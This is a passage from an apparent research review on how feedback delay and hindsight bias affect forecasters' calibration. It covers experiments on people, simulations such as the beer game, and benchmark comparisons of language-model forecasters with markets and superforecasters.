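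### Does feedback align confidence with accuracy?

Late feedback can harm calibration only if prompt feedback would have improved it. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, provide some evidence that prompt feedback does improve calibration. They gave 254 native Czech speakers pairs of short texts, one by a human and one by OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, and asked them to identify which was which. Participants judged 17 pairs, not counting attention checks, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Some participants received feedback after every answer, while the others received only a summary at the end.

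People chose correctly 65.1% of the time with feedback and 55.4% without it, though their average confidence was almost the same (4.2 and 4.3). Without feedback, each extra point of confidence was associated with 13% lower odds of a right answer, after allowing for other differences, and people who gave the top confidence rating were right less than half the time. With feedback, very confident people were usually right, but the overall link between confidence and accuracy was not statistically significant.

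The cause seems to have been participants' tendency to assume, wrongly, that the text they found easier to read was the human one. As a result, those without feedback were right much more often when the human text was the more readable of the pair. The difference was smaller among those with feedback. People who relied on this assumption had no reason to doubt it until someone told them they were wrong.

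This experiment measures discrimination better than calibration because its seven-point ratings are not probabilities. It also compares prompt feedback with no feedback during the task, so it does not show what happens when people receive the same results a week later.

*Response-based outcome predictions and confidence regulate feedback processing and learning* (Frömer, Nassar and colleagues, 2021) studied 40 people learning to press a button after a particular interval. On every attempt, participants predicted how far off they had been and in which direction, rated their confidence in that prediction and then saw the actual error. Over time, their confidence became a better guide to how accurate their predictions were, though some of this apparent improvement may come from early attempts, when participants did not yet know the target and cautiously put their predictions near the middle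 of the scale. People whose confidence was a better guide also learned the interval faster. The experiment did not vary the delay before feedback, so it supports the view that feedback is useful but does not test whether delaying it does harm.

Repeated feedback can also fail to correct overconfidence. *Even after thirteen class exams, students are still overconfident* (2016) tracked students' exam predictions through a course with far more exams than usual and found that the predictions remained too high. The researchers proposed that students make too little use of their memory of earlier results.

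### Expecting late feedback

How soon people expect feedback can affect them before they get it. Keri Kettle and Gerald Häubl tested this with students who had to give a four-minute talk. They randomly assigned each student to expect a grade on the same day or up to 17 days later, and asked them to predict it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Motivation by Anticipation*, students who expected a quick grade predicted lower grades than the others but earned higher ones.

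Time magazine reported that 271 of the 501 students in the course took part. Those who expected the earliest feedback averaged about the 60th percentile of the class, and those who expected the latest averaged about the 40th. The 230 who did not take part averaged the 50th.

This experiment comes close to testing the effect of feedback delay on overconfidence, because the researchers assigned the delay at random and recorded both predictions and grades. The gap between predictions and grades was wider when the delay was longer. The students had not yet received any feedback, so this effect came from anticipating feedback rather than learning from it. Kettle and Häubl suggest that the prospect of early disappointment makes people work harder and expect less. Each student made only one prediction, so the results can show average bias but not whether the students who predicted high marks were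 the ones who earned them.

*The Causes and Consequences of Drifting Expectations* followed 625 students who were awaiting exam grades and found that their expectations often drifted, usually downwards. The drift made a bad grade less upsetting at first, but it also made students learn less from the surprise.

Suppose a student forecasts a grade of 85 after an exam, lowers her forecast to 75 during the wait and then gets 75. The grade does not surprise her because it matches her latest forecast, although her first was ten points too high. If she judges her accuracy by the latest forecast, she will make the same mistake after the next exam. A longer wait gives expectations more time to drift, but the study did not assign students to waits of different lengths.

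### Late feedback in category learning

In the largest group of experiments on feedback delay, people learn to sort pictures into two categories by trial and error. In a "rule-based" task, they can state the rule in words, such as "large rectangles are A". In an "information-integration" task, they must combine two features in a way that is hard to put into words, for example by weighing a rectangle's size against how densely dots fill it.

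Maddox, Ashby and Bohil (2003), in *Delayed feedback effects on rule-based and information-integration category learning*, compared immediate feedback with delays of a few seconds. The delays made people worse at information-integration learning but had little effect on rule learning. Researchers usually interpret this as evidence that people have two learning systems. One tests rules and holds them in working memory, so a short delay does little to disrupt it. The other gradually links a picture to a response, and needs feedback to arrive while traces of both are still active in the brain.

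*Deferred feedback sharply dissociates implicit and explicit category learning* (Smith, Boomer and colleagues, 2014) went further by withholding all feedback until the end of each block of six pictures. Information-integration learning disappeared, and people fell back on simple rules that did not suit the task. People who had to learn a one-feature rule did as well as with immediate feedback.

In *Deferred Feedback Does not Dissociate Implicit and Explicit Category-Learning Systems*, Le Pelley, Newell and Nosofsky (2019) objected that the comparison was unfair, because the rule involved one feature and the information-integration task involved two. They added a rule with two features, such as "short, upright lines are A and the rest are B". Deferred feedback harmed learning of this rule as much as information integration, which suggests that task difficulty matters more than which system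 handles the task. In *Criterial Noise Effects on Rule-Based Category Learning*, Ell, Ing and Maddox (2009) had already found that delayed feedback can hurt rule learning when it puts a heavy load on working memory. In *The effect of feedback delay and feedback type on perceptual category learning*, Dunn, Newell and Kalish (2012) also questioned the two-system interpretation after four experiments.

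But the two sides had used different pictures, so Edmunds, Carpenter and colleagues ran five experiments, each with about 85 students, using both kinds of picture (*The effect of deferring feedback on rule-based and information-integration category learning*, 2025). Each student sorted 600 pictures, and the researchers compared accuracy over the last 100.

| Experiment | Pictures | Task | Immediate feedback | Deferred feedback |
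|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dots | One-feature rule | .85 | .84 |
| 1 | Dots | Information integration | .82 | .71 |
| 2a | Lines | Two-feature rule and information integration, combined | .82 | .71 |
| 2b | Lines | Two-feature rule | .82 | .74 |
| 3a | Dots | Two-feature rule | .76 | .72 |
| 3a | Dots | Information integration | .84 | .70 |
| 3b | Dots | Two-feature rule | .75 | .72 |
| 3b | Dots | Information integration | .82 | .70 |

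Deferred feedback hurt performance on information integration every time. It also clearly hurt performance on the two-feature rule when the pictures were lines. With dots, performance on that rule dropped by three or four points. These drops were not statistically significant, but they occurred in both experiments, so a small effect is as plausible as none. The results for lines and dots may differ because people found the features of the dot pictures hard to separate and used only one of them even when feedback was immediate.

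The table probably understates the harm, because it leaves out people who scored below 60% over the last 100 pictures. In Experiment 2b, this removed 17 people from the deferred group and only three from the immediate group. If each group began with 43 people and the people removed were guessing, including them would make average accuracy about .80 with immediate feedback and .65 with deferred feedback.

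These experiments delayed feedback and also removed the link between each answer and its result. At the end of each block, participants heard a high tone for every correct answer and then a low tone for every mistake. Someone who heard four high tones and two low ones knew that two of the six answers were wrong, but not which two, out of 15 possible pairs. Much of the harm may therefore come from losing that link. The experiments with delays of a few seconds keep the link, so they are a better test of delay alone.

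All this work is about learning a skill. Edmunds and colleagues measured only accuracy, and the earlier disputes were about accuracy and the strategies people used, so it is unclear whether confidence fell as well.

### When late feedback helps memory

Delaying the correct answer can improve memory for it. Butler, Karpicke and Roediger found in 2007 that students who saw the answers to a multiple-choice test after a delay did better on a later test than those who saw each answer immediately. Spacing is a likely reason, since people remember material better when they see it on separate occasions.

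Some of the advantage of delayed feedback comes from seeing the answer closer to the test. If one student sees the answer on Monday, another sees it on Thursday and both take a test on Friday, the second student has had less time to forget. In 2009, Metcalfe, Kornell and Finn separated this effect from the effect of the delay itself. Delayed feedback helped 11- and 12-year-olds learn vocabulary even when the time between the answer and the final test was the same. College students benefited only when the delay also shortened that time.

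Feedback can also arrive late without harming learning. *Response Format, Not Semantic Activation, Influences the Failed Retrieval Effect* (Tanaka, Miyatani and Iwaki, 2019) reports an experiment in which 27 Japanese students guessed which word went with another and then saw the right answer, either immediately or between half a minute and 12 minutes later. Wrong guesses can help people learn the right answer, and the delay did not change this benefit. But when students typed their guesses instead of saying them aloud, late feedback led to worse recall. The paper also describes an experiment by Nate Kornell in which people tried to answer trivia questions and saw the answers 24 hours later. Trying first still helped them on a test the day after that.

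These results show that people don't always learn less from late feedback. But they concern learning an answer, which the experimenter shows again with the question. To become better calibrated, people must also remember how confident they were when they first answered. A student who sees on Thursday that Canberra is the capital of Australia can learn this and still forget that on Monday she was 90% sure it was Sydney.

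### Delays between actions and effects

In a third group of experiments, participants get regular feedback, but it shows the effects of decisions they made some time earlier. The best-known example is the beer game, a supply chain simulation that staff at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have used in teaching since the 1960s. Four players act as retailer, wholesaler, distributor and brewery. Each week they order beer from the next player up the chain, which takes several weeks to arrive. They pay for every case in stock and twice as much for every case they owe a customer.

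John Sterman analysed 11 beer distribution games in *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1989). Customers bought four cases a week at first, then eight a week for the rest of the game. This change produced large swings in orders and stocks, and teams' costs averaged about ten times those of Sterman's benchmark, a simple ordering rule. Players gave too little weight to the beer they had ordered but not yet received.

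Suppose a player is 12 cases short, deliveries take four weeks, and each week she orders a quarter of the shortage on top of normal demand. She orders three extra cases in each of the first four weeks, because nothing has arrived and she is still 12 cases short. As deliveries arrive, the shortage falls to nine, six and then three cases, and she orders another 4.5 cases over those weeks. In total, she orders 16.5 extra cases when she needed 12. If she had subtracted the beer already on order from the shortage each week, her extra orders would never have totaled more than 12 cases. Her supplier sees a surge in demand and may make the same mistake with larger numbers.

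When Sterman asked players afterwards what customer demand had been, most said it had gone up and down. They blamed customers for a cycle that they and their teammates had created. Weekly results did not correct this belief, because they were consistent with fluctuating demand.

For *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making* (1995), Ernst Diehl and Sterman varied the delay. Participants managed a simulated stock of goods on their own, so they couldn't blame a teammate. As the delay grew longer and their decisions had stronger side effects on sales, they fell further behind the best possible performance. In the hardest versions, many did worse than a rule that made no corrections to the stock.

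The psychologist Berndt Brehmer found a similar weakness in people fighting a simulated forest fire. Participants directed fire-fighting units from a map, and in some versions the units' reports reached them late. A fire that looks small on an old report may already have spread, so a commander should send more units than the map seems to require, or let the units act on their own judgement. Participants did much worse when reports were late, and they generally made neither adjustment.

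*Effects of Feedback Delay on Learning* (Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman, 2009) examined what happens when a learner is wrong about the length of the delay. It simulated four learning methods, from simple trial and error to statistical regression, that had to divide resources between activities with delayed benefits. Methods that assumed the right delay could learn to divide the resources well, while those that assumed the wrong delay learned more slowly and could settle on a poor division.

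For example, a firm's training programme might lower output by two units in the month it takes place and raise it by five units three months later, for a net gain of three units per month of training. If the firm trains for three months, stops for three and repeats the cycle, output is two units below normal in the months with training and five above normal in the months without it. A manager who thinks that the effects are immediate will conclude that training lowers output by seven units, and another year of the same cycle would make her more certain of it.

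This problem differs from scarce feedback because the manager has plenty of results but matches them with the wrong decisions. Extra data can therefore raise her confidence without making her more accurate. This is an inference, because none of the studies tested whether confidence was too high. The simulations measured the methods' performance, and the experiments with people measured costs or losses.

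### A direct test

The experiments differ in what they recorded as well as in what they delayed.

| Experiments | What the researchers varied | Confidence | Comparison with results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanna and Schwarz | Time until an exam | Ratings | None for grades |
| Koriat and colleagues | Time until a memory test | Percentages | Calibration and discrimination |
| Kettle and Häubl | Expected wait for a grade | Predicted grade | Average bias |
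| Milička and colleagues | Feedback during the task or only at the end | Ratings | Mainly discrimination |
| Edmunds and colleagues | Feedback after each picture or each block | Not measured | Accuracy only |
| Beer game, stock control, fire-fighting | Lags within a system | Not measured | Costs or losses only |

None of these experiments tests whether people who get the same results later end up worse calibrated. A direct test would need to vary the horizon and the feedback delay separately, which is possible with old data. Participants could study anonymous weather or sales records up to some date and state the probability of an event one month or one year after that date. Within each horizon group, half would learn the outcomes immediately and the other half after a week. Everyone would receive the same number of results, each with the original question. After the last results, they would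 all make forecasts for a new set of records without feedback. The researchers could then compare miscalibration and discrimination across the four groups.

The earlier experiments suggest some precautions. Each person should see only one horizon, since comparing several changes people's answers. Participants should not know in advance when the feedback will come, because the expectation alone may affect their effort and predictions. The late feedback must also show which answer each result belongs to, so that the test measures the effect of waiting rather than of losing that link.

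Such an experiment would need only about 75 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in overconfidence between prompt and late feedback. This assumes that people's real overconfidence varies with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, and that each person makes 100 final forecasts. If the outcomes are independent, chance adds about 4.5 points of noise to each person's score.

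## Experiments on hindsight bias and learning from outcomes

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how foreseeable an outcome was once it is known. This bias could make it harder to learn from results, because forecasters often have only their memory of a forecast to compare with the outcome.

### Two ways to measure the bias

In the memory design, people make a forecast, learn the outcome, and then try to recall their forecast. Suppose a football fan gives the home team a 40% chance of winning, the team wins, and a week later she recalls having said 55%. Her hindsight bias is 15 percentage points. If the team had lost, recalling a figure below 40% would have counted as hindsight bias.

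In the hypothetical design, people who know an outcome estimate what they would have forecast without knowing it. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, describe two groups who watch the same match, but only one sees the ending. The group that doesn't see it estimates the home team's chances, and the other group tries to answer as if it didn't know the result. If the averages are 50% and 62% respectively, the bias is 12 points. This is a difference between the groups, because no individual gives both answers.

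Knowing an outcome can be a good reason to change one's mind, so in both designs researchers ask people what they thought, or would have thought, before they knew it. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, give the example of drawing balls from an urn with an unknown share of red and blue. If all shares were equally plausible at first, the chance of drawing blue is 50% after two red balls and two blue ones, and 57% after a third blue ball. A judge who now says 57% has learned from the last draw, and she shows hindsight bias only if she thinks she would have said 57% before it.

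### Fischhoff's stories and Nixon's trips

The hypothetical design dates from Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, which appeared in 1975. Students in Israel read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as Britain's war with the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and gave a probability to each of four possible outcomes. Fischhoff told some of them that a particular outcome had really happened, often falsely. This raised the average probability they gave it by 10.8 points. When he told other students to answer as if they did not know the outcome, the increase was still 9.2 points. (Language models can have a similar problem in tests on past events, if their training data included the outcomes.)

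The size of the effect varied widely between stories. When students tried to ignore the outcome, it averaged about 13 points for a psychotherapy case but only about one point for the Gurkha war, which Fischhoff could explain only as sampling error.

Fischhoff and Beyth used the memory design to study predictions about President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. Students estimated the chances of 15 possible outcomes of a trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. Weeks or months later, the researchers unexpectedly asked them to recall their estimates and then to say which events had happened. About three quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened. Only 57% tended to remember giving lower probabilities than they had to events they believed had not happened.

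The original forecasts were fairly well calibrated, except at the low end. Students believed that 10% of the events they had rated impossible had happened. When they recalled their forecasts, they remembered almost no such cases.

A line fitted to the typical recollections implies that students remembered a 40% forecast as 69% if they thought the event had happened, and as 32% if they thought it had not. Hindsight bias may not account for all of this shift, because people who remember a forecast poorly tend to guess something close to their usual figure for events of that kind. If students had originally thought most of the events that happened were likely, they would have remembered an unusually low forecast as higher even without hindsight bias.

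### How large the bias is

Two meta-analyses found a modest effect. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) reported an average correlation of 0.17 across 122 studies. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) reported an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations across 95 studies. A correlation of 0.17 corresponds to about 0.35 standard deviations, so the two results are close. With a difference of 0.39, a random person who knows the outcome would give it a higher probability than a random person who doesn't about 61% of the time. Guilbault and colleagues also found smaller effects for real events and case histories than for almanac questions, such as the length of a river.

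Recent attempts to repeat Fischhoff's experiment have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated the version in which people try to ignore the outcome. They tested 890 people and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, according to FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 people in Brazil, though combining all their comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12. (Their published interval, 0.07 to 0.37, is not centred on that figure, so one of the numbers may be a misprint.) FORRT lists another failed replication from 2024. The bias therefore seems to be real on average but hard to reproduce reliably with short stories, which is less surprising given how weak the original Gurkha result was.

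Hell, Gigerenzer and colleagues (1988), in *Hindsight bias*, measured the bias in a way that is useful for thinking about calibration. They asked German biology students 88 questions with numerical answers, such as the length of a hundred-mark note, and had them recall their guesses a week later. Their index is the share of the distance between guess and truth that the memory had moved:

bias = 100 × (original guess − recalled guess) / (original guess − true value).

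A student who guessed 15 cm, learned that the answer was 15.9 cm and recalled guessing 15.3 cm would score 33% on the index. The index averaged 12% when students had not written down reasons for their guesses. Across the whole experiment, 35% of recollections were exactly right, 43% had moved towards the truth or past it, and 18% had moved away from it.

### Three components

Psychologists now distinguish three kinds of hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs connect each with different causes.

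| Component | Typical belief | Proposed causes |
|---|---|---|
| Memory distortion | "I said it would happen" | People forget the forecast and rebuild it from what they now know |
| Inevitability | "It had to happen" | People find a causal story that leads to the outcome |
| Foreseeability | "I knew it would happen" | People mistake an easy explanation for certainty, want the world to be orderly, or protect their self-esteem |

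Memory distortion begins with forgetting, but Roese and Vohs give a larger role to learning the outcome, which strengthens memories that fit it. Those memories then come to mind first when people try to reconstruct what they originally thought.

A similar process can make an outcome seem inevitable. In the account of the Gurkha war, British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who believed that Britain had won rated this fact much more important than students who had heard no outcome did. The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that people looking ahead can accept that many causes might lead to many results, but when they look back, they concentrate on the one result that occurred and look for its cause, which leaves little room for chance.

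How foreseeable an outcome seems depends partly on how easy it is to explain. In several experiments, people showed more hindsight bias after giving two explanations for an outcome than after giving ten, which is harder. Sanna and Schwarz found the same effect of difficulty before exams. Motives also affect the bias, in ways that depend on the situation. People who were in control when something went wrong often say they could not have seen it coming, which excuses them, while bystanders may claim they knew it would happen. After Benjamin Netanyahu lost Israel's 1999 election, his disappointed supporters showed more hindsight bias than his opponents.

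Some experiments suggest that the components of hindsight bias can vary independently, though Roese and Vohs call this evidence sparse. The distinction matters for remedies because a complete record of her past forecasts keeps a forecaster from misremembering them, but she may still decide that an outcome was inevitable and that she will foresee the next one.

### How the bias could hide miscalibration

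Suppose a judge gives an event a 40% chance, it happens, and she later recalls having said 70%. Her squared error was 0.36, but the forecast she remembers would have had an error of only 0.09. Fischhoff argued that people who underestimate past surprises test their beliefs weakly and find little reason to change them. In an example from Fischhoff and Beyth, a judge who remembers a 30% forecast as 50% might resolve to be ready for any event she rates at 50%, which would leave her unprepared for the next one she rates at 30%. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence has applied the Nixon study to intelligence analysts, who rarely seem very surprised by the events they follow.

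How much error the bias hides depends on its size. If memory moves every forecast a fraction λ of the way towards the outcome, then

recalled forecast − outcome = (1 − λ) × (original forecast − outcome).

The judge's average overconfidence therefore appears to shrink by the same fraction λ, and her Brier score appears to be (1 − λ)² times its true value. Suppose she makes 100 forecasts of 80% and 60 come true. If λ is 12%, as in the German experiment, she remembers an average forecast of 77.6%. She would still see 17.6 of her 20 percentage points of overconfidence. Her Brier score would appear to be 0.22 when it was 0.28.

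A bias of this size does more to exaggerate discrimination. All of her forecasts were 80%, so they did not separate the events that happened from those that didn't. But she remembers giving 82.4% to the events that happened and 70.4% to the others, so she seems to have been able to tell them apart in advance. Random errors in real memories would blur this pattern, but she could still become overconfident in her ability to predict which events will happen.

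Hindsight bias can even make overconfidence look worse. In the Nixon study, the bias was stronger for events that happened than for those that did not. If the judge in this example remembered her forecasts as higher than they were only for events that happened, she would recall an average of 81.4% and think she had been slightly more overconfident than she was. The same pattern would hide more of the error of a judge whose forecasts were too low.

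In a footnote, Fischhoff and Beyth also consider the objection that people might learn well without remembering what they used to think, as long as their new beliefs are right. For example, a forecaster who now knows how often such events occur can give good probabilities whatever she recalls of her earlier views. Fischhoff and Beyth doubt that this usually happens, because they think that learning from experience generally has to be at least partly conscious and that beliefs formed in hindsight are often wrong.

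### Does hindsight bias impair later judgment?

In *Hindsight bias*, Dawson, Arkes and colleagues (1988) studied 160 physicians and trainees at four case conferences, where doctors discuss a difficult case before hearing the confirmed diagnosis. Half the audience assigned probabilities to five possible diagnoses before the announcement. The other half heard the answer first, then estimated the probabilities they would have given. The correct diagnosis was ranked as most likely by 30% of those who didn't know the answer and 50% of those who did. Less experienced doctors showed hindsight bias consistently, but more experienced ones showed it only on the easier cases.

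Doctors who think they would have got the answer may see little to learn from the conference. But this experiment compared two halves of an audience and did not test how well the same doctors judged later patients.

In *Does Hindsight Bias Impair Learning?*, Quinn, Pezzo and Foster (2018) tested learning directly by training 88 online workers for an hour to recognise paintings by Cézanne, Degas and Morisot. For 30 of the paintings, participants gave a probability for each artist, saw the answer and then tried to recall their probabilities. Those whose recalled probabilities shifted more towards the answers did worse on a final test with new questions, as Pezzo and Quinn had found in 2015. But this link disappeared when the researchers controlled for participants' visual skills and for how obvious they had found the answers. People who found the answers more obvious did better on the test,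 so their feeling of having known the answers seems to have reflected real ability.

The original link may also arise because good learners have less room to show the bias. Someone who gives the right artist a 90% chance can later remember that figure as at most ten points higher. The final test counted correct answers, so it cannot show whether the bias affected calibration.

Other studies suggest that hindsight bias can be a by-product of learning. Kreis, Pachur and Groß (2021), in *Hindsight bias in the absence of outcome knowledge*, asked 292 people to estimate the populations of countries. Their recollections of their estimates moved towards the truth even if they had seen only the populations of other countries. People who saw population figures but thought they were film budgets showed no bias. According to *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, Groß and colleagues found in 2023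 that the bias appeared alongside better estimates for new items. Someone who learns that she has been underestimating populations will revise her estimates for many countries at once, and may find it hard to recall her earlier ones. Still, more accurate estimates don't guarantee that her confidence in them is right.

Hoch and Loewenstein argued in 1989 that learning an outcome gives people useful information as well as biasing them. Suppose a judge is 60% sure of each of her answers to two questions and gets both wrong. If one correct answer seems reasonable and the other astonishes her, she has learned that the second kind of question is harder than it looks. This can improve her discrimination even if she remembers both forecasts as better than they were. She benefits only if she notices her surprise, and strong hindsight bias would make that less likely.

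Few experiments have measured confidence in later judgments. Roese and Vohs describe one by Petrocelli and Sherman in which people bet on horse races. When the researchers encouraged hindsight bias, participants became more confident about similar future bets. That would worsen the calibration of anyone already overconfident, but Roese and Vohs do not report how participants' confidence compared with later results.

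Ackerman, Bernstein and Kumar, in *Metacognitive hindsight bias*, measured calibration and discrimination. Participants answered general-knowledge questions, rated their confidence, learned half the answers and then recalled their original confidence. This design can show how memory changes how well calibrated people appear. To show that the bias impairs learning, researchers would also need to measure confidence on new questions after increasing the bias in some participants and reducing it in others. None of the studies described here did this, so the claim that hindsight bias keeps people miscalibrated remains a plausible inference.

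### Why a long wait might make it worse

A long delay gives people time to forget their forecast, so they must rely more on what they know now. Fischhoff and Beyth's results appear to give only mixed support to the idea that this increases hindsight bias. For events that students believed had happened, 67% showed the bias after two weeks and 84% after several months. For events that they believed had not happened, the figure fell from 64% to 51%. Combining the study's counts for both kinds of event gives 63% after two weeks and 67% after several months, a small difference.

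The comparison has other weaknesses. Most of the students in the later group count twice, once for each of Nixon's trips. Hell and colleagues point out that the delays also differed between classes, because students on an advanced methods course made up much of one group and introductory psychology students much of the other.

Their own experiment is better controlled, because each student was tested in both conditions. All the students recalled their guesses after a week, but they learned half the correct answers immediately after guessing and the other half just before the recall test. Among students who had no special incentive and had not written down reasons, the bias was 22% when the answer came late and about 12% when it came early. If probability forecasts behaved the same way, a student who gave a 40% chance to an event that then happened would remember saying 53% if they learned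 the outcome late and 47% if they learned it early.

This is the most direct evidence that late feedback enlarges the bias, but it covers only one week. The late answers were also fresher in students' minds at the recall test, which alone could explain the difference. The difference disappeared among students who could win a prize for accurate recall, so people could often still retrieve their original guess if they tried.

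The bias may also stop growing once people have completely forgotten their forecasts. Fischhoff and Beyth asked some students who had never made forecasts to estimate what they would have said before Nixon's trips. These students showed the bias about as often as those who had made forecasts. If forgetting a forecast is no worse than never making one, a ten-year wait might produce no more hindsight bias than a one-year wait, though the forecaster would still have fewer results to learn from.

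### What reduces the bias

Warning people about hindsight bias does not reduce it, according to Fischhoff's review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025). But Hell and colleagues reduced the average bias from 12% to 3% by asking students to write a few words explaining each guess when they made it. Writing the reasons may have made the guesses easier to remember, or students may have spent more time on those questions. The benefit may not extend to the hypothetical design. In a 1987 experiment by Martin Davies, people wrote notes on the possible results of psychology experiments, but two weeks later the notes did not reduce hindsight bias in their estimates of how likely the results had been.

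The best-supported method for reducing hindsight bias after the outcome is known is to consider how things could have gone differently. In a 1988 experiment by Hal Arkes and colleagues, physicians who knew the correct diagnosis gave a reason why each of the other possible diagnoses might have been right. They still showed some bias, but less than physicians who gave no reasons. Roese and Vohs recommend considering two or three alternatives at most, because struggling to think of more can strengthen the bias.

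Roese and Vohs call this strategy consistently effective, but a meta-analysis by Guilbault and colleagues found that studies that tried to reduce the bias did not report smaller effects than other studies. Both conclusions could be right if the meta-analysis grouped this strategy with methods that don't work, such as warnings. Researchers may also have tested remedies on tasks where the bias was unusually strong, which could hide a benefit in a comparison between studies.

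A written record of the forecast removes memory distortion more completely than any of these methods, as long as the judge consults it. Fischhoff and Beyth's students had written down their probabilities, but the researchers kept the questionnaires, so writing them down gave the students little protection. A useful record would include the exact question and the stated probability, so that the judge can't later reinterpret what she meant by "likely". If she also notes her reasons and what would have changed her mind, she can use these notes to counter the feeling that the outcome was inevitable.

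## Language models and other machine forecasters at different horizons

Researchers can give a computer model thousands of questions in a day and log every forecast, without relying on anyone's memory or patience. They still have to wait for the outcomes, so most results for AI forecasters cover horizons of hours to months. These results more often concern accuracy than calibration.

### Language models and market prices

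Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, tested language models on live questions from the prediction market Kalshi. Their benchmark, Prophet Arena, collects several forecasts of each event. Each forecast comes halfway between the previous one and the close, so an event that closes in eight days is forecast eight, four, two and one days before it closes, then at shorter intervals. Every model receives the same news articles and current market prices.

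Brier scores generally improved as the outcome approached. Several leading models scored better than the market when the outcome was far off, but the market scored better near the outcome because traders react faster to breaking news. During a game, for example, traders can watch the score, while the models have only the articles from a search.

A graph shows these scores by lead time, but the main table combines all forecasts made more than three hours before the outcome. The table covers 1,367 events that ended before 11 October 2025. The models date from 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them.

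| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 0.184 | 0.042 |
| o3 | 0.188 | 0.030 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.303 | 0.165 |
| Market price | 0.187 | 0.069 |

The best models were about as accurate as the market and better calibrated. But these ECE figures pool all lead times, so they can't show whether calibration got worse at longer ones.

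The models' long-range advantage over the market may not reflect much independent foresight, because they were given the market price. On average, they did only slightly worse with prices alone than with prices and news, and much of their skill may have come from making small corrections to the price. Early prices do have errors to correct. Le found that, more than a month ahead, Kalshi's sports prices were much too close to 50%, and 76% of Prophet Arena's events were sports. However, Yang and colleagues found that models usually gave the eventual winners lower probabilities than the market did, which is the wrong correction for that error. Their comparison combined the lead times, so the reason for the models' early advantage remains unclear.

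### Overconfidence at 7, 30 and 60 days

*LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is a rare study that measures overconfidence by horizon. It compares two ways of turning the same evidence into a forecast. In the usual method, a language model reads all the evidence and states its probabilities. In the LEAP method, the model reads one item at a time and rates how strongly that item supports each possible answer. A fixed formula then uses Bayes' rule to combine the ratings with a starting estimate.

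For example, suppose an answer starts with a 20% probability, and strong evidence is 85% likely to appear if the answer is right and 15% likely if it is wrong. One piece of this evidence raises the probability to 59%, and a second raises it to 89%. If the search finds nothing useful, the forecast stays at 20%. When several articles repeat the same report, LEAP tries to count them as one piece of evidence.

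The researchers tested both methods at horizons of 7, 30 and 60 days, using 60 tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. LEAP's overconfidence was 13.3 percentage points lower than the usual method's at 7 days and 23.3 points lower at 60 days. Its lead on a combined accuracy score grew from 6.8 points at 7 days to 11.9 points at 60 days. The gains at 30 days fell in between.

These figures are differences between the two methods, so they do not give either method's calibration at each horizon. But this measure of overconfidence can't be negative, so the usual method must have been overconfident by at least 13.3 points at 7 days and 23.3 points at 60. Chen and colleagues conclude that the usual method still concentrates its probability on one answer as the evidence gets weaker, while LEAP spreads its probabilities more widely. With all horizons combined, LEAP reduced the Brier score from 0.269 to 0.206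 and the ECE from 0.184 to 0.088.

The starting estimate mattered most. When the researchers removed it, the expected calibration error rose to 0.213, worse than the usual method's. This fits the argument that forecasters can stay calibrated at long range by falling back on a good base rate.

The sample of 60 tasks is small, averaging 20 per horizon. More than half of the full benchmark's 347 tasks are questions about existing facts that the researchers rewrote to resemble forecasts. For those tasks, the cutoff date only limits what the search can find. If the sample has a similar mix, many of its tasks provide little evidence about forecasting further ahead.

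### Comparisons with the best human forecasters

ForecastBench, a live test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is better designed for studying horizons. It takes some questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites and generates others from regularly updated data, such as share prices. Each standard question generated from data requires eight forecasts, for outcomes 7, 30, 90, 180, 365, 1,095, 1,825 and 3,650 days ahead, according to slides from ForecastBench (2025). As in the surveys of economists, the subject stays the same while the horizon changes.

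In autumn 2025, the best language model had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system came from Cassi AI. The July announcement compares overall accuracy and gives no separate scores by horizon or for calibration.

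The dates show that this parity is mostly at short horizons. Cassi's leading entry has 10 May 2026 in its name. If the company entered it that day, only its 7-day and 30-day forecasts on the data-based questions had come due by the end of July. The 90-day and 180-day forecasts came due in August and November, but the one-year forecasts come due in May 2027 and the ten-year ones in 2036.

Good Judgment objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the questions resolved so far were mostly short-range and rich in data. The company sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison, but few long-range questions have had time to resolve, which supports its point about horizons. The superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the institute has to adjust statistically for the different questions that newer systems answer.

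On ForecastBench's market questions, as on Prophet Arena, forecasters see the current price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had reliably beaten that price, after allowing for the number of comparisons. A forecaster may therefore match the superforecasters on these questions partly by staying close to the price.

The newest live comparison, which Metaculus ran in the summer of 2026, also found a very small gap between humans and AI. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, which could easily be chance. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The results came out on 1 December, so this comparison too covers only questions answered within months.

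### Models that use their own forecasts as inputs

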